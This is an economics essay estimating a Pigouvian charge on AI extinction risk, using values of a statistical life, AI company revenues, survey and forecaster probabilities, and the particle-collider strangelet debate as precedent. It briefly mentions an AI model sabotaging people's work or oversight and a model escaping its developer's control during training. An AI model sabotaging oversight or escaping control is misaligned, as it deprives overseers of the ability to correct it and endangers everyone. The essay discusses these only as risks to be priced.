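# How Large a Pigouvian Charge on AI Extinction Risk Would Be

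## What a Pigouvian charge on extinction risk is and how it is calculated

A Pigouvian charge is a tax or fee equal to the harm that an activity does to people who are not party to it. Taxes on carbon emissions and tobacco are similar, though governments rarely set them at exactly the level of the harm. A Pigouvian charge can also apply to a risk of harm, such as the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about the chance that AI causes extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. The economist Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in the Australian government, cites the survey in his May 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction*.

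A company that adds to extinction risk earns the revenue from its models, while other people bear nearly all of the added danger. A Pigouvian charge would make the company pay for that danger as it creates it. At roughly the values that US regulators use for small risks of death, an extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction costs $83 billion.

### External harm and Pigou's remedy

The charge is named after the English economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he argued that industrialists generally consider the private return on their operations and ignore the social return, so they do too much of whatever costs society more than it costs them. One of his examples was smoke from factory chimneys, which he called "a heavy uncharged loss on the community" (reproduced in Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I*) because it damaged buildings and vegetables at no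 cost to the factory. Factory smoke is still the textbook case of an external harm, a cost that someone imposes on others and does not pay.

Suppose a factory puts out 100 tonnes of soot a year, and each tonne does $30 of damage in the town. The factory could clean up the first tonne for $1, the second for $2, and so on up to $100 for the last. Pigou's remedy is a charge of $30 a tonne. The factory then cleans up 30 tonnes, because each of those costs no more than the charge, and pays $2,100 on the other 70. Cleaning up more would be a waste, since the thirty-first tonne costs $31 to clean up and does $30 of damage.

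A charge based on the cost of prevention could be too high or too low. If the town charged $100 a tonne, the price of getting rid of the last tonne, the factory would clean up everything and spend $5,050 to avoid $3,000 of damage. If the town charged $5, the price of a cheap filter, the factory would stop after five tonnes and leave 25 more that were worth cleaning. If the charge equals the harm, the regulator needs to know only the harm, and the factory can work out what cleaning costs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, gives the general rule that a corrective rate should approximate the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit does, and that a lower rate leaves some of the harm unpriced. What an AI developer spends on safety research is therefore the wrong basis for a charge, because that budget can be small even when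 the danger is large.

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that a factory and its neighbours could strike their own bargain if bargaining cost them nothing, and that a tax could make matters worse. Depending on who held the right to the air, either the neighbours would pay the factory to stop or the factory would pay them to put up with the smoke. This may well be true of a factory with a handful of neighbours, but it has little relevance to a risk that 8.3 billion people share.

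### The value of a statistical life

Soot mostly damages things that have market prices. Economists need another measure for a risk of death, and regulators have used the value of a statistical life (VSL) for decades. The VSL is the total amount that many people would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some pollutant this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL for that group is $10 million.

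Most of the evidence on what people would pay comes from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safer jobs that are otherwise alike, and the difference in pay divided by the difference in risk gives a VSL. CGO (2020), from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, gives the example of a worker who requires at least $100 to accept an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of death, which again implies a VSL of $10 million. Other researchers use surveys to ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk.

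The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases its figure on 26 such estimates, 21 from wages and five from surveys, which range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) puts the mean of a curve fitted to them at $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. The EPA acknowledges that the studies date from 1974 to 1991 and that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error. Two other departments rely on newer studies and use higher values. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has adopted $14.1 million for 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose table starts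 at $9.1 million for 2012 and rises with prices and real incomes. A round $10 million is below all three values. Multiplied by the 8.3 billion people alive, it gives a reference valuation for extinction of $83 quadrillion, or $83,000 trillion.

The VSL is "the value of reducing your risk of death by a little bit", as Alan Krupnick, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, describes it in the institute's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page of answers for the public, EPA warns that the VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. EPA rules typically change a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and ordinary job risks are smaller still, so the VSL is a reasonable guide to a one-in-a-million risk and a poor guide to a large one.

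Applying one American figure to the whole world is also a choice. People in poorer countries would pay less for the same cut in risk because they have less money, so a total based strictly on what people would pay would be below $83 quadrillion. US practice is a partial precedent for a uniform value. The EPA's science advisers support raising the VSL as incomes grow over time, but not varying it between richer and poorer people alive today.

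Agencies can also decline to put a dollar figure on health. *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (Borunda, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped doing so for the benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, saying the estimates were too uncertain. The agency still considers the health effects, but Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, told Borunda that benefits without a dollar amount are easier to ignore when the costs to industry still have one. An extinction risk that nobody has priced is easier to ignore for much the same reason.

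### The formula

The charge is a multiplication:

**charge = probability increment × lives counted × value per life**

The probability increment is the amount by which an action raises the probability of extinction, compared with not taking it. If training and releasing a new AI model raises that probability by one in a million, multiplying by 8.3 billion lives gives 8,300 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, the charge is $83 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other increments, and its last column gives the charge per living person.

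| Probability increment | Expected deaths | Charge | Charge per living person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8.3 | $83 million | $0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 83 | $830 million | $0.10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 830 | $8.3 billion | $1 |
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | $83 billion | $10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 | $830 billion | $100 |
| 1 in 10,000 (one basis point) | 830,000 | $8.3 trillion | $1,000 |
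| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 million | $83 trillion | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100 (1%) | 83 million | $830 trillion | $100,000 |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in any of them changes the charge in the same proportion. The value per life is the better-known input. HHS's high estimate is a little over three times its low one, whereas informed guesses about the probability can easily differ by a factor of a thousand. Unlike soot, an increase in the probability of extinction can't be measured with an instrument, and Faivre and Cen describe the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe as inherently speculative. They also observe that policymakers often tax a measurable proxy when the harm is intangible. The computing power used to train a model would be an obvious candidate. A poor proxy undertaxes some dangerous activity and overtaxes some harmless activity.

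If the harm lies in the future, the formula also divides by (1 + r)^t, where t is the number of years until the harm and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. Kearsley's tables use rates of 3 and 7 percent. For a catastrophe ten years away, the $83 billion charge falls to about $62 billion at 3 percent and $42 billion at 7 percent. People will pay more for safety as they get richer, so HHS raises its VSL by 1.117 percent a year, which brings the 3 percent figure up to about $69 billion. Discounting is therefore a modest correction over a decade, and it becomes decisive only when the lives counted include generations centuries away.

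### The charge, willingness to pay, and spending on prevention

The charge is what someone owes for adding to a risk, whereas willingness to pay is the most that people would give up to remove it. Willingness to pay is limited by what people have, but the charge is not. Most people could pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk. At the same rate, removing a 1 percent risk would cost $100,000 each, which is more than most of the world's people own. The total would be $830 trillion, which is several times the yearly output of the world economy and more than any population could pay. The formula still gives that amount as the charge on a developer who imposes the risk, which suggests that a VSL estimated from small risks does not apply to one this large.

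For larger or growing risks, economists tend instead to calculate the share of its consumption a society would give up to remove the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates this share for several paths that AI might take. In one, the risk of extinction rises over time but stays below an assumed ceiling of 0.000001. Even then, a planner acting for society would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove the risk, particularly if the planner is patient and AI is expected to bring fast growth.

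How much is worth spending on prevention depends on how much risk the money can remove. Suppose a project adds one basis point to the probability of extinction, so that the charge is $8.3 trillion, and $50 billion of safety work would halve the added risk. The work is well worth the money because it cuts the charge by $4.15 trillion. If removing the other half would cost $6 trillion, the developer would do better to pay the remaining $4.15 trillion or, more likely, drop the project. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones's result that it would be worth spending more than 8 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk, in a baseline that ignores future generations. That figure is an estimate of worthwhile prevention spending, not of the charge, and it depends partly on Jones's assumptions about how well such spending works.

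### Why the market leaves the risk unpriced

Markets price some dangers. Insurers charge more to cover a house in a flood zone, and a firm that expects lawsuits takes more care. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Extinction would leave no claimant, court or company, so any payment has to be made beforehand.

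A developer would bear only a small part of the loss from extinction. For a company worth $1 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $1 million, or $1.1 million if it also counts the lives of 10,000 staff at $10 million each. The expected harm to everyone else from the same risk is $83 billion. A company that weighs only its own losses will run risks tens of thousands of times larger than it would if it had to pay for the harm to others.

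Leigh describes the problem as a missing market for survival, in which reducing the risk benefits society more than it benefits whoever does it. Future people have the most at stake, but they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. A country that pays for safer laboratories shares the benefit with every other country, so each has reason to hope that another will pay. Firms profit from capability, while much of the gain from safeguards goes to rivals and the public. Leigh adds that politicians get little credit for disasters that never happen. He does not recommend a charge or any other single policy.

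His argument about future people depends on the total view, on which additional good lives make the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so people who never exist lose nothing. The arguments about countries and firms don't depend on the total view, and neither does the reference valuation, which counts only people alive now and comes to $83 quadrillion.

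Competition between developers adds to the risk. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the term "hazard externality" for the fact that each AI lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In an illustrative model from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing labs pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule on research. The hazard externality is only part of the reason they move faster. The contest for commercial leadership explains about 65 percent of the extra risk from racing if development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if the chance is 25 percent. These figures come from an assumed scenario and are weak evidence about the real odds.

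Even Gan's common rule would fall short of a Pigouvian charge, because it maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out losses to everybody else. Current policy does not charge labs for adding to the risk. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

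## A charge on one AI developer, compared with its revenue

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, takes in roughly $50 billion a year. At $83 billion for each one-in-a-million increase in the probability of extinction, a year's revenue would cover an increase of about 0.6 in a million. This is the company's break-even risk, where the charge equals its revenue. OpenAI would have money left for its other costs only if it added less risk than that in a year.

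### Break-even risk

The calculation is the formula for the charge run backwards:

**break-even risk = annual revenue ÷ (lives counted × value per life)**

The charge would equal OpenAI's revenue at an extinction risk of 0.6 in a million, which is $50 billion divided by $83 quadrillion. Dividing the revenue by the world's population leads to the same answer. It comes to $6 per person, and at $10 million per life, $6 is the price of a 0.6-in-a-million chance of death. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so this is about the risk of a 50-mile drive.

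OpenAI is a private company, and its revenue figures come from leaks. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI ended November with an annualised run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. A run rate is the revenue of a short period, such as a month or a day, scaled up to a year. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its own. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Four such quarters would total $40 billion, which would lower the break-even risk to 0.48 in a million.

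Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its accounts in October 2026 when it filed to list its shares. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports its revenue for the first half of the year. An amended filing showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Four quarters at that level would make $68 billion. In an October 2026 review of AI forecasts, Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion of annualised revenue for the two companies together by July. The figures above add up to $118 billion, though they mix a leaked run rate with a reported quarter.

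Alphabet, Google's parent, is much larger. Its third-quarter revenue was $127.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), or $510 billion a year at that rate. About half of that comes from search, and it is hard to tell how much of it comes from AI. Google Cloud, which sells AI models along with ordinary computing, brought in $30.71 billion in the quarter. The table has rows for Alphabet, Google Cloud, and Amazon, the world's largest company by revenue.

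| Company | Annual revenue | Break-even risk, per million | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 0.60 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | 0.82 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Google Cloud | $123 billion | 1.5 | 1 in 680,000 |
| Alphabet, all businesses | $510 billion | 6.1 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Amazon, 2025 | $717 billion | 8.6 | 1 in 120,000 |

The value per life changes these figures only a little. OpenAI's break-even risk is 0.91 in a million at the US health department's low value of $6.6 million, and 0.28 in a million at its high value of $21.5 million.

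Break-even risk measures how much risk a company could pay for, not how much is acceptable. Alphabet could pay for ten times as much risk as OpenAI because of its large advertising revenue, but a one-in-a-million increase in risk does $83 billion of harm whichever company causes it. Anthropic's break-even risk rose about twelvefold in a year, from 0.07 to 0.82 in a million, because its sales did.

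### A bill of $830 billion

For an increment of 1 in 100,000 in extinction risk, the charge is $830 billion, more than any company's revenue in 2025. Amazon, which ranked first in the Fortune Global 500 according to *The Fortune Global 500 gets top-heavy—and more powerful than ever* (Brady, 2026), reported net sales of $716.9 billion for that year (Amazon, 2026), $113 billion less than the charge. Its 2026 sales may come close. *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the company expects its fourth-quarter sales to grow by 12 to 16 percent, and growth at that pace over the whole year would mean sales of $803 billion to $832 billion. The charge equals more than 16 years of OpenAI's current revenue and about 12 years of Anthropic's.

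Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that no business has ever had a trillion dollars of revenue (Amazon, 2026). A company that reached that level would have a break-even risk of 12 in a million. The 500 largest companies in the world, whose combined revenue Brady puts at $43.1 trillion, could pay for an increase in extinction risk of only about 1 in 1,900 with a full year's revenue.

A correctly calculated charge can be larger than a company's revenue. In the soot example, a factory whose smoke did more damage than its goods were worth would close, and the charge would have worked as intended. Two things complicate this conclusion for AI, and later sections deal with both. Buyers often get more from a product than they pay for it, so revenue can understate what society would lose if the company closed. Also, a company that expects bankruptcy has little reason to care whether it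 will owe $830 billion or ten times that.

### Revenue, profit or company value

Revenue overstates what a developer can pay, because most of it has already been spent on computers and staff. Nolan reports that Anthropic spent $17.5 billion in the third quarter against revenue of $17 billion, and made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. On that measure, its break-even risk is zero. The company's adjusted figures, which leave out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, show a margin of 15 percent, or about $10 billion a year. That would cover the charge on an added risk of 0.12 in a million.

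OpenAI has no profit from which to pay a charge. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability", and according to Forlini it expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year. Alphabet's operating income of $40.58 billion a quarter would pay the charge on about 2 in a million of added extinction risk a year. Amazon, the company with the highest revenue in the world, had an operating income of $80 billion in 2025, which would not quite have paid the charge on one in a million.

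These accounts can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but Rijo notes that $72.4 billion of it was non-cash charges for changes in fair value. A young company may also choose to make losses while it builds data centres. If the charge depended on profit, such a company could add risk without paying. The harm doesn't depend on the developer's accounts, so the charge should be calculated without using profit or revenue, and then compared with them.

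Market value is a better yardstick than revenue for a single decision that opens up years of business, since investors price a share by the profits they expect over the company's whole life. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That would cover the charge for adding 21 in a million to extinction risk. Apple, the most valuable company at $5.1 trillion, could cover 61 in a million. But Anthropic's owners could pay out its full value only once. Investors also set the price believing that no such charge exists, and if a government announced one, much of the value would probably vanish before the government could collect the charge.

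Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is slightly more than the $830 billion charge for adding 1 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction. Investors will apparently finance sums of this size over many years if they expect a return, which suggests that the charge could still influence a real decision, even though it exceeds any company's 2025 revenue.

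### Lives valued by national income

All the figures so far use the American value of $10 million for every life, although people in poorer countries would pay less for the same cut in risk. Economists describe how much less with the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. To estimate a value for a country without good studies of its own, they adjust the American figure:

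**VSL in a country = US VSL × (income per person there ÷ US income per person)^elasticity**

In a country with a tenth of American income, an elasticity of 1 gives a VSL of $1 million, a tenth of the American $10 million. An elasticity of 0.5 gives $3.2 million, and 1.5 gives about $320,000. The choice of elasticity matters most for the poorest countries, where incomes are furthest from American incomes and researchers have done the fewest studies.

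The best-known global estimates come from W. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman's *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017). They used 953 estimates from 68 studies of wages and job risks, and found that the income elasticity of the VSL was 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly above 1 elsewhere. The elasticity was higher among people with lower incomes, which explained the difference. They calculated values for 189 countries from an American VSL of $9.6 million and averaged them within each World Bank income group. The table multiplies these averages by rounded populations totaling 8.3 billion.

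| Countries | People | Average VSL | Total value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.7 billion | $107,000 | $0.07 quadrillion | 0.5% |
| Lower-middle income | 3.3 billion | $420,000 | $1.4 quadrillion | 10% |
| Upper-middle income | 2.9 billion | $1.2 million | $3.5 quadrillion | 25% |
| High income | 1.4 billion | $6.4 million | $9.0 quadrillion | 64% |
| World | 8.3 billion | $1.7 million | $14 quadrillion | 100% |

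The total is about a sixth of the reference valuation, and a rough check supports it. At an elasticity of 1, a country's total value is proportional to its national income, and world output is a little under four times American output. Valuing 340 million Americans at $10 million each and multiplying by four gives $13.6 quadrillion. If incomes are compared by what they buy locally rather than at market exchange rates, world output is nearly seven times America's and the total is about $23 quadrillion.

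At $14 quadrillion, a one-in-a-million increment costs $14 billion and a 1-in-100,000 increment costs $140 billion. Every break-even risk rises about sixfold.

| Company | Break-even risk at $10 million per life | Break-even risk at income-adjusted values |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.60 per million | 3.6 per million |
| Anthropic | 0.82 per million | 4.9 per million |
| Google Cloud | 1.5 per million | 8.8 per million |
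| Alphabet, all businesses | 6.1 per million | 36 per million |
| Amazon, 2025 | 8.6 per million | 51 per million |

Lower values for poorer countries keep the charge closer to what people there would choose. The average VSL in low-income countries implies that a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about 11 cents. If a developer offered someone there $10 to bear that risk, they would probably be glad to accept, and a regulator who insisted on the American price might block a bargain they wanted. Using the same VSL everywhere does more damage when poor people pay for the safety themselves. A government with $100 a head to spend on health would be foolish to use the American VSL to decide which road barriers to buy.

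The second argument has little force here, because the money comes from a rich company. The first loses some force because no one plans to hand out the 11 cents. Lower values for poorer people also mean a developer pays less for harming them. In a 1995 chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the economist David Pearce and colleagues valued a life at about $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones. Delegates from developing countries objected strongly, and the dispute held up agreement on the report's summary. The US Environmental Protection Agency still adjusted for income in 2023, when it valued deaths abroad from climate change by applying an elasticity of 1 to its American figure.

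An economic argument also supports the uniform $10 million. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. If a regulator weights the poorer person's dollars accordingly, a VSL of $1 million becomes $10 million. The weights exactly cancel the income adjustment whenever the income elasticity of the VSL is 1 and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. The reference valuation can therefore be read as counting everyone's safety equally, measured in dollars held by Americans. That seems the more suitable unit for a bill to an American company, though a reader who rejects the weights would use $14 quadrillion.

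### Published probabilities of AI extinction

Either way, the break-even risks are far smaller than the published estimates of the danger. In Katja Grace and colleagues' late-2023 survey, the median answer was 10 percent when the question gave humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and 5 percent for most other wordings. The means were higher, between 14 and 19 percent, because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates.

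These answers are weak evidence about the exact probability. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the median answer for it was twice as large. Different researchers answered the different versions, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap suggests that many of them had no settled estimate. The survey's questions also covered a permanent loss of human power, which people might survive, and the VSL only prices deaths.

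Forecasting panels have answered narrower questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, who have strong records on short-term questions. It defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a 2024 follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the risk for weeks. They estimated the chance of a slightly broader outcome, which included an irreversible collapse of civilisation. At the end the concerned group's median was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent, so the discussion did very little to bring them together.

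The tournament's early results don't settle which group is right. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups greatly underestimated this progress, the superforecasters more so, but they were about equally accurate across all the questions with known answers.

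The last column of this table gives each probability divided by OpenAI's break-even risk.

| Who gave the estimate | Probability | Equal parts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, 2024 | 20% | 330,000 |
| AI researchers, 2023, loss-of-control wording | 10% | 170,000 |
| AI researchers, 2023, general wording | 5% | 83,000 |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% | 50,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 6,300 |
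| Sceptics, 2024 | 0.12% | 2,000 |

The sceptics' estimate is perhaps the most informative, because it implies a large charge even though they think extinction from AI is very unlikely. If their 0.12 percent risk were split equally among 1,000 model releases between now and 2100, each release would add a risk of 1.2 in a million, and the charge on it would be about $100 billion, twice OpenAI's annual revenue. At the income-adjusted values, the charge would be $17 billion, which OpenAI could pay.

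### What one developer adds

Equal shares are only an illustration. A total probability covers every developer and several decades, along with whatever armies and criminals do with the technology. The charge applies to the difference that one action makes:

**increment = probability of extinction if the developer acts − probability if it does not**

The second term depends on what everybody else would do. If a new model carries a 10-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and nobody else would ever build a similar one, the increment is the full 10 in a million and the charge is $830 billion. If a rival would release a similar model six months later, and would use the time for testing that lowered its model's risk to 8 in a million, the increment is 2 in a million and the charge falls to $166 billion. If the rival were careless and its model carried a risk of 12 in a million, the increment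 would be negative. By the same logic, the first developer would then be owed $166 billion for releasing its model before the rival.

Anthropic has long justified its own existence with an argument of this kind, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers at the front who care about safety. The argument may be correct, but any lab can make it about the others, and a regulator cannot observe what a rival would have done. A developer facing a large charge would have a strong incentive to describe its competitors as close behind and reckless.

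Even with perfect information, charging each developer for the risk it adds can fail to deter a dangerous release. Suppose two labs could each release the same dangerous model, and the risk is 10 in a million whether one or both do so. If each lab expects the other to release, its own release adds no risk and it owes nothing. Both then release, and the charges total zero despite $830 billion of expected harm. If each lab instead expects the other to hold back, each faces a charge of the full $830 billion and neither releases.

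One solution is to bill whichever lab goes first for the whole increase in risk. Another is to use a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, which gives each member of a group its average contribution over every order in which the members could have joined. Here each lab adds 10 in a million if it goes first and nothing if it goes second, so each would pay for 5 in a million, or $415 billion. Under both solutions the payments add up to the whole harm, but neither is a Pigouvian charge in the strict sense, because a lab's bill no longer equals the harm it could have prevented by itself.

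The claim that a rival would do it anyway is also weaker if the rival has to pay the same charge. A rival facing an $830 billion charge may well not release its model six months later. A regulator that covered every leading developer could therefore compare each release with a world in which the others also pay. A charge levied by only one country would achieve less, because foreign labs could still go ahead, so a domestic lab's release would add less risk.

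Even if rivals would have built the same system with the same risk later, the developer has brought the danger forward, and people lose the years they would otherwise have had. If people have about 40 years left on average, a $10 million life is worth roughly $250,000 a year. A 5 percent risk of extinction that arrives one year sooner then takes away 415 million expected years of life, worth about $104 trillion. Bringing it forward by one day costs $284 billion. With the sceptics' 0.12 percent, a whole week costs about $48 billion, which is close to OpenAI's revenue for a year. These figures leave out the benefits of AI, which would also arrive earlier. But the argument that someone else would have built the system next month reduces the charge by much less than one might expect.

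Developers assess the risks of their own models, but not as numerical probabilities that could be used to calculate a charge. In a 2025 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work or oversight, Anthropic rated the risk that the model would contribute to a later catastrophe as very low but not negligible. A developer could honestly use those words for a probability of one in a million, which would mean a charge of $83 billion, or one in a billion, which would mean a charge of $83 million. The smaller charge is less than OpenAI's revenue for one day.

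### One charge per model or a charge every year

The break-even figures compare a year's revenue with the risk added that year, so a developer that releases several models has to fit all of them under the same limit. Amazon's cloud division, which resells other companies' AI, added six models from OpenAI and four from Anthropic between one quarterly announcement and the next. At that rate OpenAI would release 24 a year, and the break-even risk for each would be 0.025 in a million, or about 1 in 40 million. Most of the danger probably comes from the strongest model in a family, so the charge on the smaller versions would be very small.

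A single charge at release would cover all the risk the model ever adds, so the right comparison is with the model's lifetime revenue. If a model brings in $50 billion a year and its successor replaces it after two years, the release can add up to 1.2 in a million to the risk of extinction before the charge exceeds the revenue.

A yearly charge would instead cover the risk that a model adds while it is running. For a model that adds a 0.2-in-a-million risk of extinction each year and runs for three years, the developer would pay $16.6 billion a year, or $49.8 billion in advance at release. The totals are the same before discounting, but a developer on the yearly charge can save $16.6 billion by withdrawing the model a year early, whereas one that has paid in advance saves nothing unless the regulator gives refunds. Yearly payments also let the regulator correct the estimate as people learn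 how the model behaves.

Withdrawing a model doesn't end the risk if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can keep a copy and run it indefinitely. Publication then adds the whole increment of risk at once, so the whole charge should fall due that day. A model can also be dangerous before any customer uses it, for example if it escapes its developer's control during training or internal testing. A charge on releases alone would miss that risk and give developers a reason to keep their most dangerous models for their own use.

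## Particle colliders: the first attempts to put a price on a small risk of extinction

Physicists, a judge and a few lawyers argued about the cost of a tiny chance of extinction long before anyone sold access to AI models. The dispute began in 1999 over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that it could make a particle that would consume the Earth. A similar dispute followed in 2008 over the much larger Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Almost every physicist thought the danger negligible, but the charge for it could still be large, because at the reference valuation even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction costs $83 million.

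### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

The scare started with letters to *Scientific American*. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recounts how a reader asked whether Brookhaven's new collider might create a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea in his reply. He mentioned that the machine might produce strangelets, lumps of a new form of matter, but said that a doomsday was not plausible in that case either. In July 1999 the London *Sunday Times* ran an article titled "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

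Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet would contain these and a heavier kind, strange quarks, in roughly equal numbers. Nobody has observed one. Some theorists have speculated that such matter could be more stable than ordinary nuclei, and that a strangelet could then turn the matter it touched into more of itself.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, breaks the feared disaster into five steps. Stable strange matter has to exist. Some lumps of it, called strangelets, have to be stable with a negative charge, since nuclei are positive and would repel a positive lump. The collider has to be able to make a negative strangelet. The strangelet has to survive the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material. It then has to fuse with one nucleus after another in a runaway reaction. According to Dar, De Rújula and Heinz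 (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, and it might eventually leave a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the planet. That could take many years, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

The theory of quarks was too hard to calculate with for physicists to prove every step impossible, so they also looked for natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years, and the Moon is still there. This gives a simple upper bound:

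**probability bound = collisions planned at RHIC ÷ comparable collisions the Moon has survived**

Brookhaven planned about 200 billion collisions over ten years. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the laboratory's four reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, estimated how many comparable collisions cosmic rays have caused on the Moon, then divided by a million because most strangelets made there would be moving too fast to survive. If collisions of iron with iron at RHIC's energy are comparable, about 20,000 trillion remain, and the upper bound on the risk is 1 in 100,000. If collisions at the lower energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator also count, the bound falls to 2 in 100 billion. If only nuclei as heavy as gold at RHIC's full energy count, the Moon provides no useful limit.

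The weak point in this argument is that strangelets made on the Moon would be moving fast. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus there, so any strangelet they make flies onward and probably breaks up. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. Dar and colleagues therefore counted collisions between pairs of cosmic rays in space, where slow strangelets would drift into the gas that forms stars and later destroy those stars in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the chance of a disaster at RHIC to 2 in 100 million over ten years. For a slower disaster, which would destroy the Earth within a billion years or so, the limit is 2 in a million.

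Jaffe and colleagues found a gap in this argument as well. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but far less than the millions of years a star takes to form would be dangerous in a laboratory but harmless in space. They thought this contrived and relied mainly on theory. One model of how particles clump together implied a chance of about 2 in 10^35 that RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet during its life. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, also listed ways around the astronomical evidence, and agreed that they did not affect the theoretical arguments.

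The table converts the bounds into expected deaths and charges, using today's population and the reference valuation.

| Evidence and assumption | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.17 | $1.7 million |
| Supernovae, fast disaster | 2 in 100 million | 166 | $1.7 billion |
| Moon, gold on iron, older accelerator's energy | 2 in a million | 16,600 | $166 billion |
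| Supernovae, slow disaster | 2 in a million | 16,600 | $166 billion |
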